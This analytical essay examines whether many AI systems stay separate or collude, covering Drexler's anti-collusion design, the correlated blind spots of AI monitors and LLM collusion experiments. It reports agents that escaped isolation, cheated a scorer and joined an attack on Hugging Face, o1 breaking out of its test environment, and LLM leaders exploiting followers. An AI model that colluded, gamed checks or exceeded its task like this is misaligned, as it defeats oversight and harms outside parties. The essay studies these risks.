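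The results probably carry over best to a marketplace with a list of members, good records and deposits it can seize, because it is likely to detect violations and can collect its fines. Detection and collection are both much less likely on the open internet. An owner who can abandon an account loses only what is in it, so in many cases no fine is large enough to be a deterrent.

A race between AI laboratories has only a few serious competitors, all well-known, which ought to make cooperation easier than among strangers. But the temptation to cheat is large. Suppose a laboratory would gain $20 billion by secretly skipping six months of safety work. If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $80 billion to deter it. If evaluators inside the company, as Amodei proposes, raise the chance to 80 per cent, a penalty just above $25 billion is enough. But a laboratory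 that expected its next model to put it beyond anyone's reach would be in the last round of the game, so a future penalty would not deter it.

Between states, there may be nobody to impose a penalty, and better monitoring can add to the danger. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people read the reports and decide whether to retaliate, but they have orders to retaliate immediately, and the result is the same. A delay before retaliation would give people time to find the fault, but each country would have to believe that it could survive the delay and that the other was also willing to wait.

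## Whether many AI systems stay separate or come to act as one

All four proposals depend on AI systems that are really separate. Sutton's proposal relies on cooperation between parties with different goals, and Ostrom's relies on monitors who are willing to report a neighbour. Buterin's needs rivals who will defend themselves against the strongest AI, and Drexler's needs critics who catch what the designer missed.

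Having many AI programs may provide none of the safety benefits of decentralization. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. Programs from different makers may still do better by combining against everyone else. Customers may also prefer a single agent that does everything, in which case the market would not produce many separate programs.

### The pull from tools to agents

A tool AI gives an answer and leaves a person to act on it. The standard example is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and gains nothing by misleading the driver. Some people working on AI safety hoped that very advanced AI could remain a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that it won't, because agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

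The first part of the argument is that human review limits how much time faster software can save. Suppose a program takes ten hours to draft a set of contracts and a lawyer takes two hours to check them. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes more than two hours. Without the lawyer, it would take six minutes. The faster the software gets, the more reason a company has to remove the person, even if the results are slightly worse.

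People may also stop being useful for checking AI systems' work. When grandmasters first played chess with computer help, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

The second part is about intelligence. An agent is a program that can act, so it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and when to look something up. It can also behave like a tool by only answering questions. A well-trained agent should therefore never do worse than a tool, and it will often do better.

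This is a good argument that companies will build agents, though Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow them down. But it doesn't show that one agent should do every job. For example, a program that trades shares without human approval is an agent even if it can do nothing else.

Drexler expected many agents with limited tasks. He denied only that a single all-purpose agent would offer anything that a collection of services couldn't. For example, a separate program can choose the training data. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument for the single agent.

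Companies have moved towards building AI agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes this to user demand and adds that training AI on harder problems tends to make it more driven, whether or not the developers want that. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a test that wasn't working.

### What became of the narrow services

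Many products now run on the same few general models. Developers often set such a model to work for long periods as an agent, which splits the job among subagents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used agents this way for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents. METR had about 1,300 records of the attacking agents' work to read, most of them very long. It gave the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents.

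Drexler's 2019 account of the division of labour holds up well. Large tasks are still divided among components with different roles, even when one model could in principle attempt the whole task. He was also right that learning and acting can be separated. Language models got much of their knowledge by predicting text, without acting in the world, which also weakens Gwern's claim that intelligence depends on agency.

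Drexler's picture of narrow AI services describes the individual services poorly. As he came to accept, one general model can fill many narrow roles, so a subagent that summarizes documents can usually write software as well. Tasks also last longer than he envisioned. An agent that works for days needs to remember what it has done, so it loses some of the safety of a program that starts each job afresh.

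The roles have therefore stayed more separate than the programs that fill them.

### One model behind many checks

Suppose several reviewers that all run on one model check a hospital's plans. In 2 per cent of cases the model has a blind spot, and every copy misses the flaw. In the other 98 per cent, each copy misses it one time in five, independently of the others. A single reviewer then misses about 22 per cent of flaws, three together miss 2.8 per cent, and ten miss about 2 per cent. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 2 per cent.

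If five of the ten reviewers instead run on another company's model, which independently has blind spots in 2 per cent of cases, the chance that all ten miss a flaw falls to about 0.04 per cent. Real models are less independent because their developers train them on much of the same text. Still, the first few reviewers from the second company reduce the chance of missing a flaw more than any number of extra copies from the first.

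Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, apply this worry to AI supervisors. Developers increasingly put one model in charge of watching others, with the power to stop them. Supervisors built the same way as the agents they watch may inherit those agents' biases, and several supervisors may come to agree with each other for bad reasons. Bisconti and colleagues want supervisors to have different sources of information and separate powers. They offer an argument and a classification of risks but no measurements.

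METR found something similar when its GPT-5.6 Sol agents read records from other GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader failed to spell out that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent for a second opinion, and it replied that the first reader might have made the conduct sound too worrying.

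METR saw no sign that either reader was lying, but it couldn't rule out lying in its analysis as a whole. A different model might have made the same mistake, so the case doesn't prove that the shared model was to blame. Still, the second opinion added very little, as one would expect from a copy of the same model.

### Why AI systems might combine cheaply

Copies of an AI system can fail together without intending to. Systems with different goals can also decide to act together, and this may be much easier for AI systems than for people.

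People spend a lot on lawyers, audits and guards because they can't see each other's intentions. AI systems that can read one another's code, as *Gaming the Future* imagines, could check promises that people have to take on trust. They might also share their exact memories and simulate one another to see how each would behave.

In the extreme case, AI systems could merge. Suppose one system controls 60 units of computing power and another controls 40, and each spends a quarter of its units on guarding against the other, leaving 45 and 30 for their own goals. If they jointly build a successor that serves both their goals, weighted 60 to 40, it has no rival to guard against and can use all 100 units. Each goal then gets a third more computing power than before. Merging benefits both systems even if their goals differ, as long as those goals aren't exact opposites.

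A merger of this kind would undermine checks and balances. The United States Constitution, which Miller, Peterson and Duettmann take as their model, works partly because politicians find it hard to collude for long. AI systems that deal with each other honestly and peacefully might still act as a single government towards people, and they would have little reason to give people a share.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will come to act as one soon. Today's models have no explicit written goal, so another system has nothing simple to read or merge with. A system could also display one program and run a different one. And a system that always revealed itself honestly would be easy to exploit, so each has a reason to withhold some information.

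These obstacles may not last. Developers can try far more designs for minds than evolution did, and a company whose agents coordinate well has an advantage over its rivals, so someone will very likely look for designs that coordinate better. AI systems also don't have to merge completely to harm outsiders, just as separate companies can collude to fix prices.

### How to make collusion fail

Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion even among AI systems much more capable than themselves. He made the case in his 2019 report and again in 2022, and restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for a self-interested AI.

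He would arrange the work so that colluding is difficult and systems benefit from exposing one another. Several different systems compete to propose solutions, and several different critics compete to find faults in those solutions. One honest critic can be enough to foil a conspiracy. Each system is a fixed copy that sees only the information its task requires and remembers nothing from earlier tasks.

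The last condition, a lack of memory, prevents services from trading favors across rounds. Suppose a critic earns a point for exposing a flaw in a hospital design. To keep the critic quiet, the design service has to offer something worth more than that point, such as overlooking the critic's own errors next time. But without memory, the design service can't keep that promise and the critic can't check whether it did. The prospect of future rounds made cooperation possible in the repeated token game, but it also makes collusion possible, so Drexler removes it.

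This puts him at odds with the other proposals. Reputation, long relationships and open records help agents cooperate honestly, but they also help them conspire. A marketplace could keep the records itself and let inspectors read them, while the agents start each job with no knowledge of earlier ones. That would work for an agent that critiques building designs, but less well for one that has to choose a trustworthy supplier or run a shop for months.

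Opponents of Drexler's plan reply that much smarter systems will find a way to cooperate that the designers didn't foresee. The systems might not need memory or messages. An AI critic could reason that other capable systems would all do better by staying quiet, predict that they will see this too, and stay quiet itself. This is most plausible for copies of one model, since each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself.

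Drexler answers that dismissing a promising approach takes something closer to a theorem than a general appeal to the systems' cleverness. He has a point, because the objection as stated would rule out any arrangement. But his critics have reason to worry even without a theorem, since there may be no second try if the plan fails with superintelligent systems. Drexler would therefore use the systems early on to plan and build strong defences, so that later systems could do little damage even if they did conspire.

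Collusion is also harder in a larger group. A design service needs an understanding with only one critic if there is just one, but if there are ten varied critics, all ten have to go along. Running ten critics costs more, and withholding information from them makes each one worse at its job. These drawbacks look acceptable for a power station or a new AI model, but an ordinary software company won't accept them unless somebody makes it.

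### Two firms and two products

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested collusion and its remedies in a Cournot market, a standard model of competition in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they could see up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes on their plans.

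The firms can earn more by dividing the market. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, whose setting the experiment was built to reproduce, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other firm's cheap product for 50. The price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of its expensive one, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheap product, it can make 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800. Customers then get 60 units of each product instead of about 73, at a higher price.

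Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the firms had gone in this direction by looking at how concentrated each product was in one firm and how unevenly each firm split its output between the two products. They compared both figures with the competitive outcome and converted them into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A complete division of the market in the example above would score 4.

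They then compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, they had a written instruction not to collude or divide the market. In the third, software enforced published rules by watching the market and issuing warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines began at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 per cent, and firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

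| | No rules | Written instruction only | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written instruction achieved almost nothing. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the instruction (3.60) than without it (2.93). Abdullah X found the opposite in his experiment with the confidential file, where a detailed written rule was enough. But his rule forbade one clearly defined act and the planner had no profit at stake, whereas these firms had to give up money to avoid a pattern that builds up over many rounds.

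The software had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the penalties did not work by threat alone. The formula for the fines shows why they could be effective. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm about 356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent takes 630 from a profit of 1,800, so it deters a firm that expects to be caught more than 56 per cent of the time. Once the fine takes the whole profit, a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter the firm.

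The improvement for customers may be smaller than the table suggests. The software based its penalties partly on the same measures of concentration and specialization that produced the score, so a firm that learned to avoid penalties would automatically score better. Those measures also don't include the price. In Lin's study, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the demand curve above, that puts 85 units of each product on the market and lowers the price to 57.50, so customers pay less than under ordinary competition even though the firms have divided the market.

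Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms might learn to get around fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market leaves out a great deal. They were also testing their own proposal. The result is still useful because all six combinations of models behaved better with penalties, and a marketplace could run such software.

The experiment also included pairs of models from different developers, which made up three of the six combinations. Without rules, these mixed pairs had an average score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. Using models from different developers did nothing to prevent collusion in this experiment. This weakens the idea that a variety of models is protection in itself, but the experiment didn't test Drexler's whole plan. Both firms had the same goal, both remembered past rounds, and neither could earn anything by exposing the other. Adding a third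 firm that profited by entering the divided market, or a buyer's agent that could report the collusion, would have brought the experiment closer to his plan.

### Agents that were supposed to be apart

The largest known case of coordination among AI agents came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR counted about 1,200 agents that worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

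This case is strong evidence that the intended isolation between AI systems can fail. Drexler's plan needs limits on what systems can tell each other, and the developer here believed it had such limits. The case is also evidence that agents will accept losses for a group, since some risked failing their own task to learn something for the others.

It tells us much less about agents that differ. About 95 per cent of the participants ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had the same kind of task, and many had a version that was impossible to complete honestly, so one good method of cheating would help them all. A researcher also told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

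The agents also had most of what Drexler would remove. They could remember what they had done, share what they knew and work together for days, and their aims mostly coincided. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in his summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of their effort went into fooling an automated scorer.

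Even these near-copies didn't coordinate automatically. They sometimes interfered with each other's work or mistook one agent for another, and they had to invent rules about who was in charge of what. Agents with different owners and conflicting goals would presumably find it harder to coordinate. But the mixed pairs in the Cournot market divided it without communicating, so having different makers doesn't guarantee that agents will stay separate. To find out how much diversity helps, researchers would need to put agents from several developers into a situation like OpenAI's, give them different jobs, and reward some of them for reporting the rest.

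## Whether cooperation survives great differences in power

Even if AI systems stay separate and deal honestly with one another, they may have little reason to cooperate with us. People trade with those who have something they need, and usually leave alone those who are too hard to rob. A very capable AI system might need nothing from us and be able to rob us easily.

Foresight Institute expects AI systems to become major players in the economy before long, and hopes that specialization will keep a place in it for humans. One reader of *Gaming the Future* replied that orangutans are specialized in things people can't do, yet have no place in the human economy. Hardly anyone wants to harm orangutans, but people clear their forest to plant oil palms, and orangutans don't own the land, so they can't refuse to sell it.

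In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't apply to them and they could own nothing. Hume added that Europeans had imagined themselves to be this much stronger than American Indians, and had thrown off justice, and even humanity, in dealing with them. The stronger side may therefore stop respecting the weaker side's rights too early, because it mistakenly believes that the weaker side can't hit back.

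Stronger species often leave weaker ones in peace because the weaker ones are useful, troublesome to fight, or out of the way. People could wipe out honeybees, but they would lose the crops that bees pollinate. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because that is easier than killing them, and few people ever think about plankton. The number of such cases is weak evidence about how a much more powerful AI would treat people, because the same reasons may not apply. People are not out of the way, for example, since they occupy much of the world's best land and use a great deal of its electricity.

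### What a weak party can charge

A strong party can produce 90 units alone, or 100 using a field that a weak party owns. The weak party can produce nothing alone. If they split the gain of 10 equally, the strong party ends with 95 and the weak party with 5.

The strong party could also seize the field. If it loses *c* in doing so, it ends with 100 − *c*, which is more than 95 whenever *c* is below 5.

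| Cost of seizure | Strong party gets by seizing | Strong party gets by trading | It prefers to | Weak party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95 | Seize | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | 95 | Seize | 0 |
| 6 | 94 | 95 | Trade | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 95 | Trade | 5 |

Defence that raises the cost of seizure from 3 to 6 restores trade, but raising it further to 50 adds nothing to the weak party's share. The defence also has to be cheap. The weak party keeps 3 if a fence costs it 2, but a fence that costs 6 isn't worth building.

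Without a fence, the weak party might still avoid a fight. If seizing the field would cost the strong party 3, the weak party can offer the use of it for 2, which leaves the strong party with 98 instead of the 97 it would get by force. Both do better than in a fight, but the strong party may offer only 1 the next year.

If the strong party then finds a way to produce 99 units without the field, the field adds only 1 unit. Splitting that unit equally leaves the strong party with 99.5 and the weak party with 0.5. The strong party also has less to gain from seizing the field, because seizure is now worthwhile only if it uses up less than 0.5 units. The weak party is safer than before, but its income is a tenth of what it was. Defence can prevent robbery but not this loss of income, which comes from lower demand for what the weak party sells.

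### Gains from trade without a living wage

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. In the earlier example, a person spent an hour planning two home repairs that the AI system could have planned in four minutes.

If an AI system can do an hour of a worker's work in four minutes, and anyone can rent it for $3 an hour, those four minutes cost 20 cents, and nobody will pay the worker more than that for the hour. If the system becomes ten times faster and the rent stays the same, the most she can earn falls to 2 cents an hour. Both sides still gain from the trade. Working horses ran into the same limit when tractors and lorries arrived. They could still pull carts, but for most of them the work was worth less than their feed.

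The limit could also be high. If computing power were so scarce that an hour of the system's time was worth $3,000 in other work, such as designing drugs, the four minutes would be worth $200 and she could earn a very good wage. That would last only while computing power was hard to expand, and a price of $3,000 an hour would give companies a strong incentive to expand it.

Competition for scarce land can hurt people even if nobody robs them. A hectare that grows a family's food could instead hold solar panels for a data centre. If the family can pay $500 a year in rent and the data centre can pay $5,000, a family that rents the land loses it. A family that owns the hectare can lease it out and buy food from somewhere else. As people become able to earn less by working, their living depends more on what they own.

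### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from wages to government and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people's work and thought to function. They think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and firms lose them as customers.

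All of this can happen without an AI system rebelling. As in Critch's story of the automated firms, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Firms also have other reasons to replace people. They can copy an AI system in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. They must pay social security contributions for their staff and follow safety rules, but few such costs apply to software. Students also stop training for a job once they think machines will take it. Fewer people can then do the job well, which gives firms another reason to automate it.

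Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of all spending and increase it by 3 per cent a year, while AI systems direct the other 10 per cent and increase theirs by 20 per cent a year. After thirty years, people spend more than twice as much as at the start but direct only 8 per cent of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy, as the data centre outbid the tenants.

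Governments might not correct this. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reason to be much weaker for a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Firms that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Oil states are a partial precedent. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives can last. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and researchers studying AI-enabled coups warn that a future government might not need people for either.

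Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that it isn't enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. No single experiment supports their argument, and its conclusion depends heavily on who owns the machines. If most people held shares in AI companies, the profits would give them an income, so they could remain customers after they stopped being workers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or a basic income might keep people prosperous, but they doubt that human owners could closely direct AI labour that works so fast and on such a large scale.

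*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That progress needs funding, and if millions of customers lost their wages, many firms would lose revenue and might cut their spending on AI. But firms could also sell to one another, as Critch's firms do, and then the progress could continue without us.

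### Legal rights for AI systems

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts that courts enforce, to give both sides a reason to keep the peace. An AI system that earns money by trading with people, and can keep it, would have something to lose from a war with them. People would lose something in such a war too, because they would no longer have the AI system's work.

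A small game shows how this could work. People can either leave an AI system alone or try to shut it down, and the AI system can either leave people alone or attack them. The numbers are each side's payoffs for each combination of choices.

| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 15 | 0 |
| Attack | 12 | 3 |

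Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade is worth 5 to each side, peace becomes the better choice as long as the other side also keeps it. Attacking is still the better response to an attack, so with these numbers each side has reason to keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The gains from trade depend on enforcement. An AI system has no reason to work for a month if its employer can switch it off on payday and keep the money. A promise never to switch it off would make peace somewhat more attractive, but it wouldn't give the system an income that it would lose in a war. *When the AI Dam Breaks* supports a legal framework of this kind by comparing it with our own freedoms, which come with responsibility for our actions. It adds that trying this with AI systems would require very rigorous testing.

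The argument weakens as the AI system becomes stronger. If trade with people is worth only 1 to the AI system, peace gives it 11 and an attack still gives it 12. People would need defences that reduced what it gets from attacking to less than 11. They would also need a court that could enforce contracts against it. Although human police can stop a person from emptying an AI system's bank account, they can't make the system pay damages if it is stronger than they are.

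Property rights for AI systems might even speed up gradual disempowerment. An AI system that owns property can save and invest for centuries without buying food or a pension, so AI systems would probably own a growing share of the world's wealth. Kulveit and colleagues worry that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. A tax on this wealth could give everyone an income, but only if the AI systems remained willing to pay it or unable to refuse. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore addresses the risk of war better than the risk that people become economically unimportant.

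### When the strong stop needing the weak

Polycentric governance offers weaker parties two kinds of protection, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. They can leave for another group, or stay and complain, vote and help change the rules.

Weaker farmers had a say in running the canals Ostrom studied partly because stronger farmers needed their help. In much of Nepal, the farmers near the intake need those at the tail to help repair their mud dams. Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner pointed out in the 1990s that a permanent concrete dam can remove this need, and that the tail farmers may then get less of the water. The new dam makes the canal easier to run but weakens the tail farmers' bargaining position, even if everyone keeps to the rules. Capable AI could similarly weaken the bargaining position of anyone who works for a living.

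*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore a different weakness of exit. Each agent can work alone, at a cost of 1 per round, or join a group in which one agent, the centre, makes the decisions. A group's total cost is also 1 per round, whatever its size, and its members share it equally. Each follower loses a further 0.6 by giving up control. A dishonest centre can also take 0.4 per round from any follower it chooses.

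In a group of seven, an honestly treated follower contributes 0.14 to the shared cost and loses another 0.6. This total loss of 0.74 is smaller than the loss from working alone, but an exploited follower loses 1.14 in total and would have done better alone. The smallest group worth joining has three members, since a follower in a group of two would lose 1.1 even under an honest centre.

Members save more in large groups, but the centre has less reason to treat each of them well. The centre's share of the costs rises from 0.33 to 0.5 when one of three members leaves, but only from 0.05 to about 0.053 when one of twenty leaves. Followers must also stay for five rounds before they can leave, so the centre can exploit them until then. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the threat of exit deters the centre from exploiting followers in groups of up to seven, if exploited followers always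 leave and nobody replaces them. If they notice and leave only half the time, the same formula gives a limit of five.

By this reasoning, thirty agents need at least five centres if exit alone is to keep every centre honest. This is a better argument for many authorities than the usual one, that different jobs suit different scales, because it explains why a single authority would be dangerous even if it were the cheapest. The paper cites an experiment with Chilean fishers by Chávez and colleagues that fits the model fairly well. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often all joined one group. Without monitoring, they split into many more, much smaller groups.

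### Thirty agents who could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran the game with language models, in ten simulations of 30 agents each. All the agents used GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two GPT-6 models in the study. Five simulations began with everyone under one centre, and five with everyone independent. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Exploited followers always left at the end of the period, and any agent without a group could offer to lead a new one.

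| | Began under one centre | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| How often centres exploited each follower, after the first period | 52.9% of rounds | 42.2% of rounds |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100 per cent means that the followers together did worse than if they had all worked alone. Some of the centres' advantage comes from the rules of the game, because only followers lose by giving up control. Even an honest centre would receive 83 per cent of the gains in a group of three and 36 per cent in a group of seven. But followers in any group of three or more would have done better under an honest centre than by working alone.

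Leaving did not protect followers because the centres could replace them. Departed agents often got the chance to rejoin, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues included to represent turnover in real organizations. Large groups also attracted new members because each member paid less, and some grew to 14 agents before they broke up. Some of the centres' written explanations show that they expected membership to recover after they exploited followers. Victims who could warn others, or who never came back, would probably have restrained the centres more.

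A more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, was less deterred by the prospect of losing followers. Given 1,988 of the decisions that Luna's centres had faced, it started new exploitation in 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. When only Sol exploited, it mostly cited how soon it could replace lost members, while Luna cited the higher costs of a smaller group. These explanations may not be the real causes of the models' choices. Sol's choices also never affected what happened next, so the comparison can't show how a society of Sol agents would develop.

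In these simulations, every agent had the same abilities, and any of them could lead. People who deal with a far more capable AI system would start from a worse position. The option to leave would help them only if their leaving would cause the system a loss and they had somewhere better to go. The dairy farmer with one buyer met neither condition.

The simulation didn't test voice, because followers couldn't vote a centre out or forbid exploitation. People can do both now, and they could also vote to give themselves shares in AI companies or to tax the profits. But if Sutton is right that power flows to the most intelligent, people would have to use their votes to secure protections that last after their bargaining power is gone.

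### Unequal access to agents

Large differences in power may appear among people before any AI system is stronger than all of them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) consider whether people can get an AI agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because one person can hand work to many of them and they compete directly with other people's agents. A fast computer makes its owner more productive, but a good negotiating agent can also take money from someone whose agent is worse.

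In Anthropic's office market, a mild example of unequal power, the stronger model got better prices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites that work among several early studies in which the worse-equipped agent predictably lost.

The number of agents could matter as much as their quality. A landlord might send agents to search a lease for a clause that would let him keep the tenant's deposit. If each agent has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 100 agents searching independently will succeed. The advantage is smaller if the agents think alike, and Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding very similar agents helped much less.

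Even people who can afford an agent get little use from it if it can't connect to banks, databases and shops, and the companies that own these can refuse access or charge for it. Governments might sell foreigners weaker versions of their best agents. People with few other resources may also come to depend on their agents most, so they would suffer most when an agent made a mistake or the service stopped.

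Agents could also narrow some gaps. A free agent could fill in benefit forms or dispute a hospital bill, work that richer people already hire professionals to do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. This will depend partly on whether a user's agent works for the user or for the platform.

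The proposed remedies include a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work when one person sells furniture to another, but they wouldn't help a tenant in a city where every landlord has a better agent than hers, since she still needs somewhere to live.

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have access to a good enough agent. They leave open whether governments should provide the agent or subsidize private ones, because a single public supplier could weaken competition and leave everyone dependent on it. A good enough agent would protect a tenant from obvious traps, but the landlord could still buy a better one. It is hard to say how much better, because researchers have hardly begun to measure these gaps outside experiments.

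### Defence for people with and without property

The personal AI assistant that Buterin wants everyone to have could also protect people from bad bargains. People make predictable mistakes, so they sometimes agree to trades that leave them worse off, and a very intelligent seller would be good at finding such trades. This matters for voluntary cooperation because consent protects people only if they have a fair idea of what they are agreeing to.

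Buterin's programme of defensive technology could prevent a massacre and still leave many people poor. Defence helps people who own property most. If nobody can take their land or their shares in AI companies, they may be able to live off them long after their work has lost its value. Clean air and secure software would protect a family without property from disease and theft just as well, but wouldn't give the family an income.

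Some harms also arise without an attack. Waste heat from computers is a minor problem today, but if AI systems multiplied until it warmed the whole planet, people could lose the climate they depend on even though every system had paid for its electricity and respected everyone's property. Locks and filters wouldn't help. People would have to agree on a limit to total heat and enforce it, as Ostrom's water users did with pumping, and the stronger party would have to accept the limit.

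### Services that want nothing

Drexler's narrow AI services would avoid part of the problem, because none of them would compete with people for land or money on its own behalf. The inequality would then be between people who owned the services and people who didn't.

Narrow AI services would still push down wages, because limiting each program to a bounded task doesn't limit how many jobs such programs can replace. A program that drafts a contract for a few cents and then stops takes as much work from a lawyer as an AI agent with broader goals that drafts it for the same price.

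Sharing the proceeds of AI services could become cheap for their owners. If a few people owned all the services, and these produced goods worth $100,000 per person each year, a 10 per cent tax on that output would give everyone $10,000 a year. If output grew tenfold, the same tax would give everyone $100,000. The tax would hardly change the owners' way of life, and many of them might be glad to pay it.

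AI services that can do the work of officials and soldiers would make their owners less dependent on everyone else. Obedient programs would collect a tax or block it depending on who controlled them. Even a well-designed tax could then last only as long as the owners chose to keep paying it.
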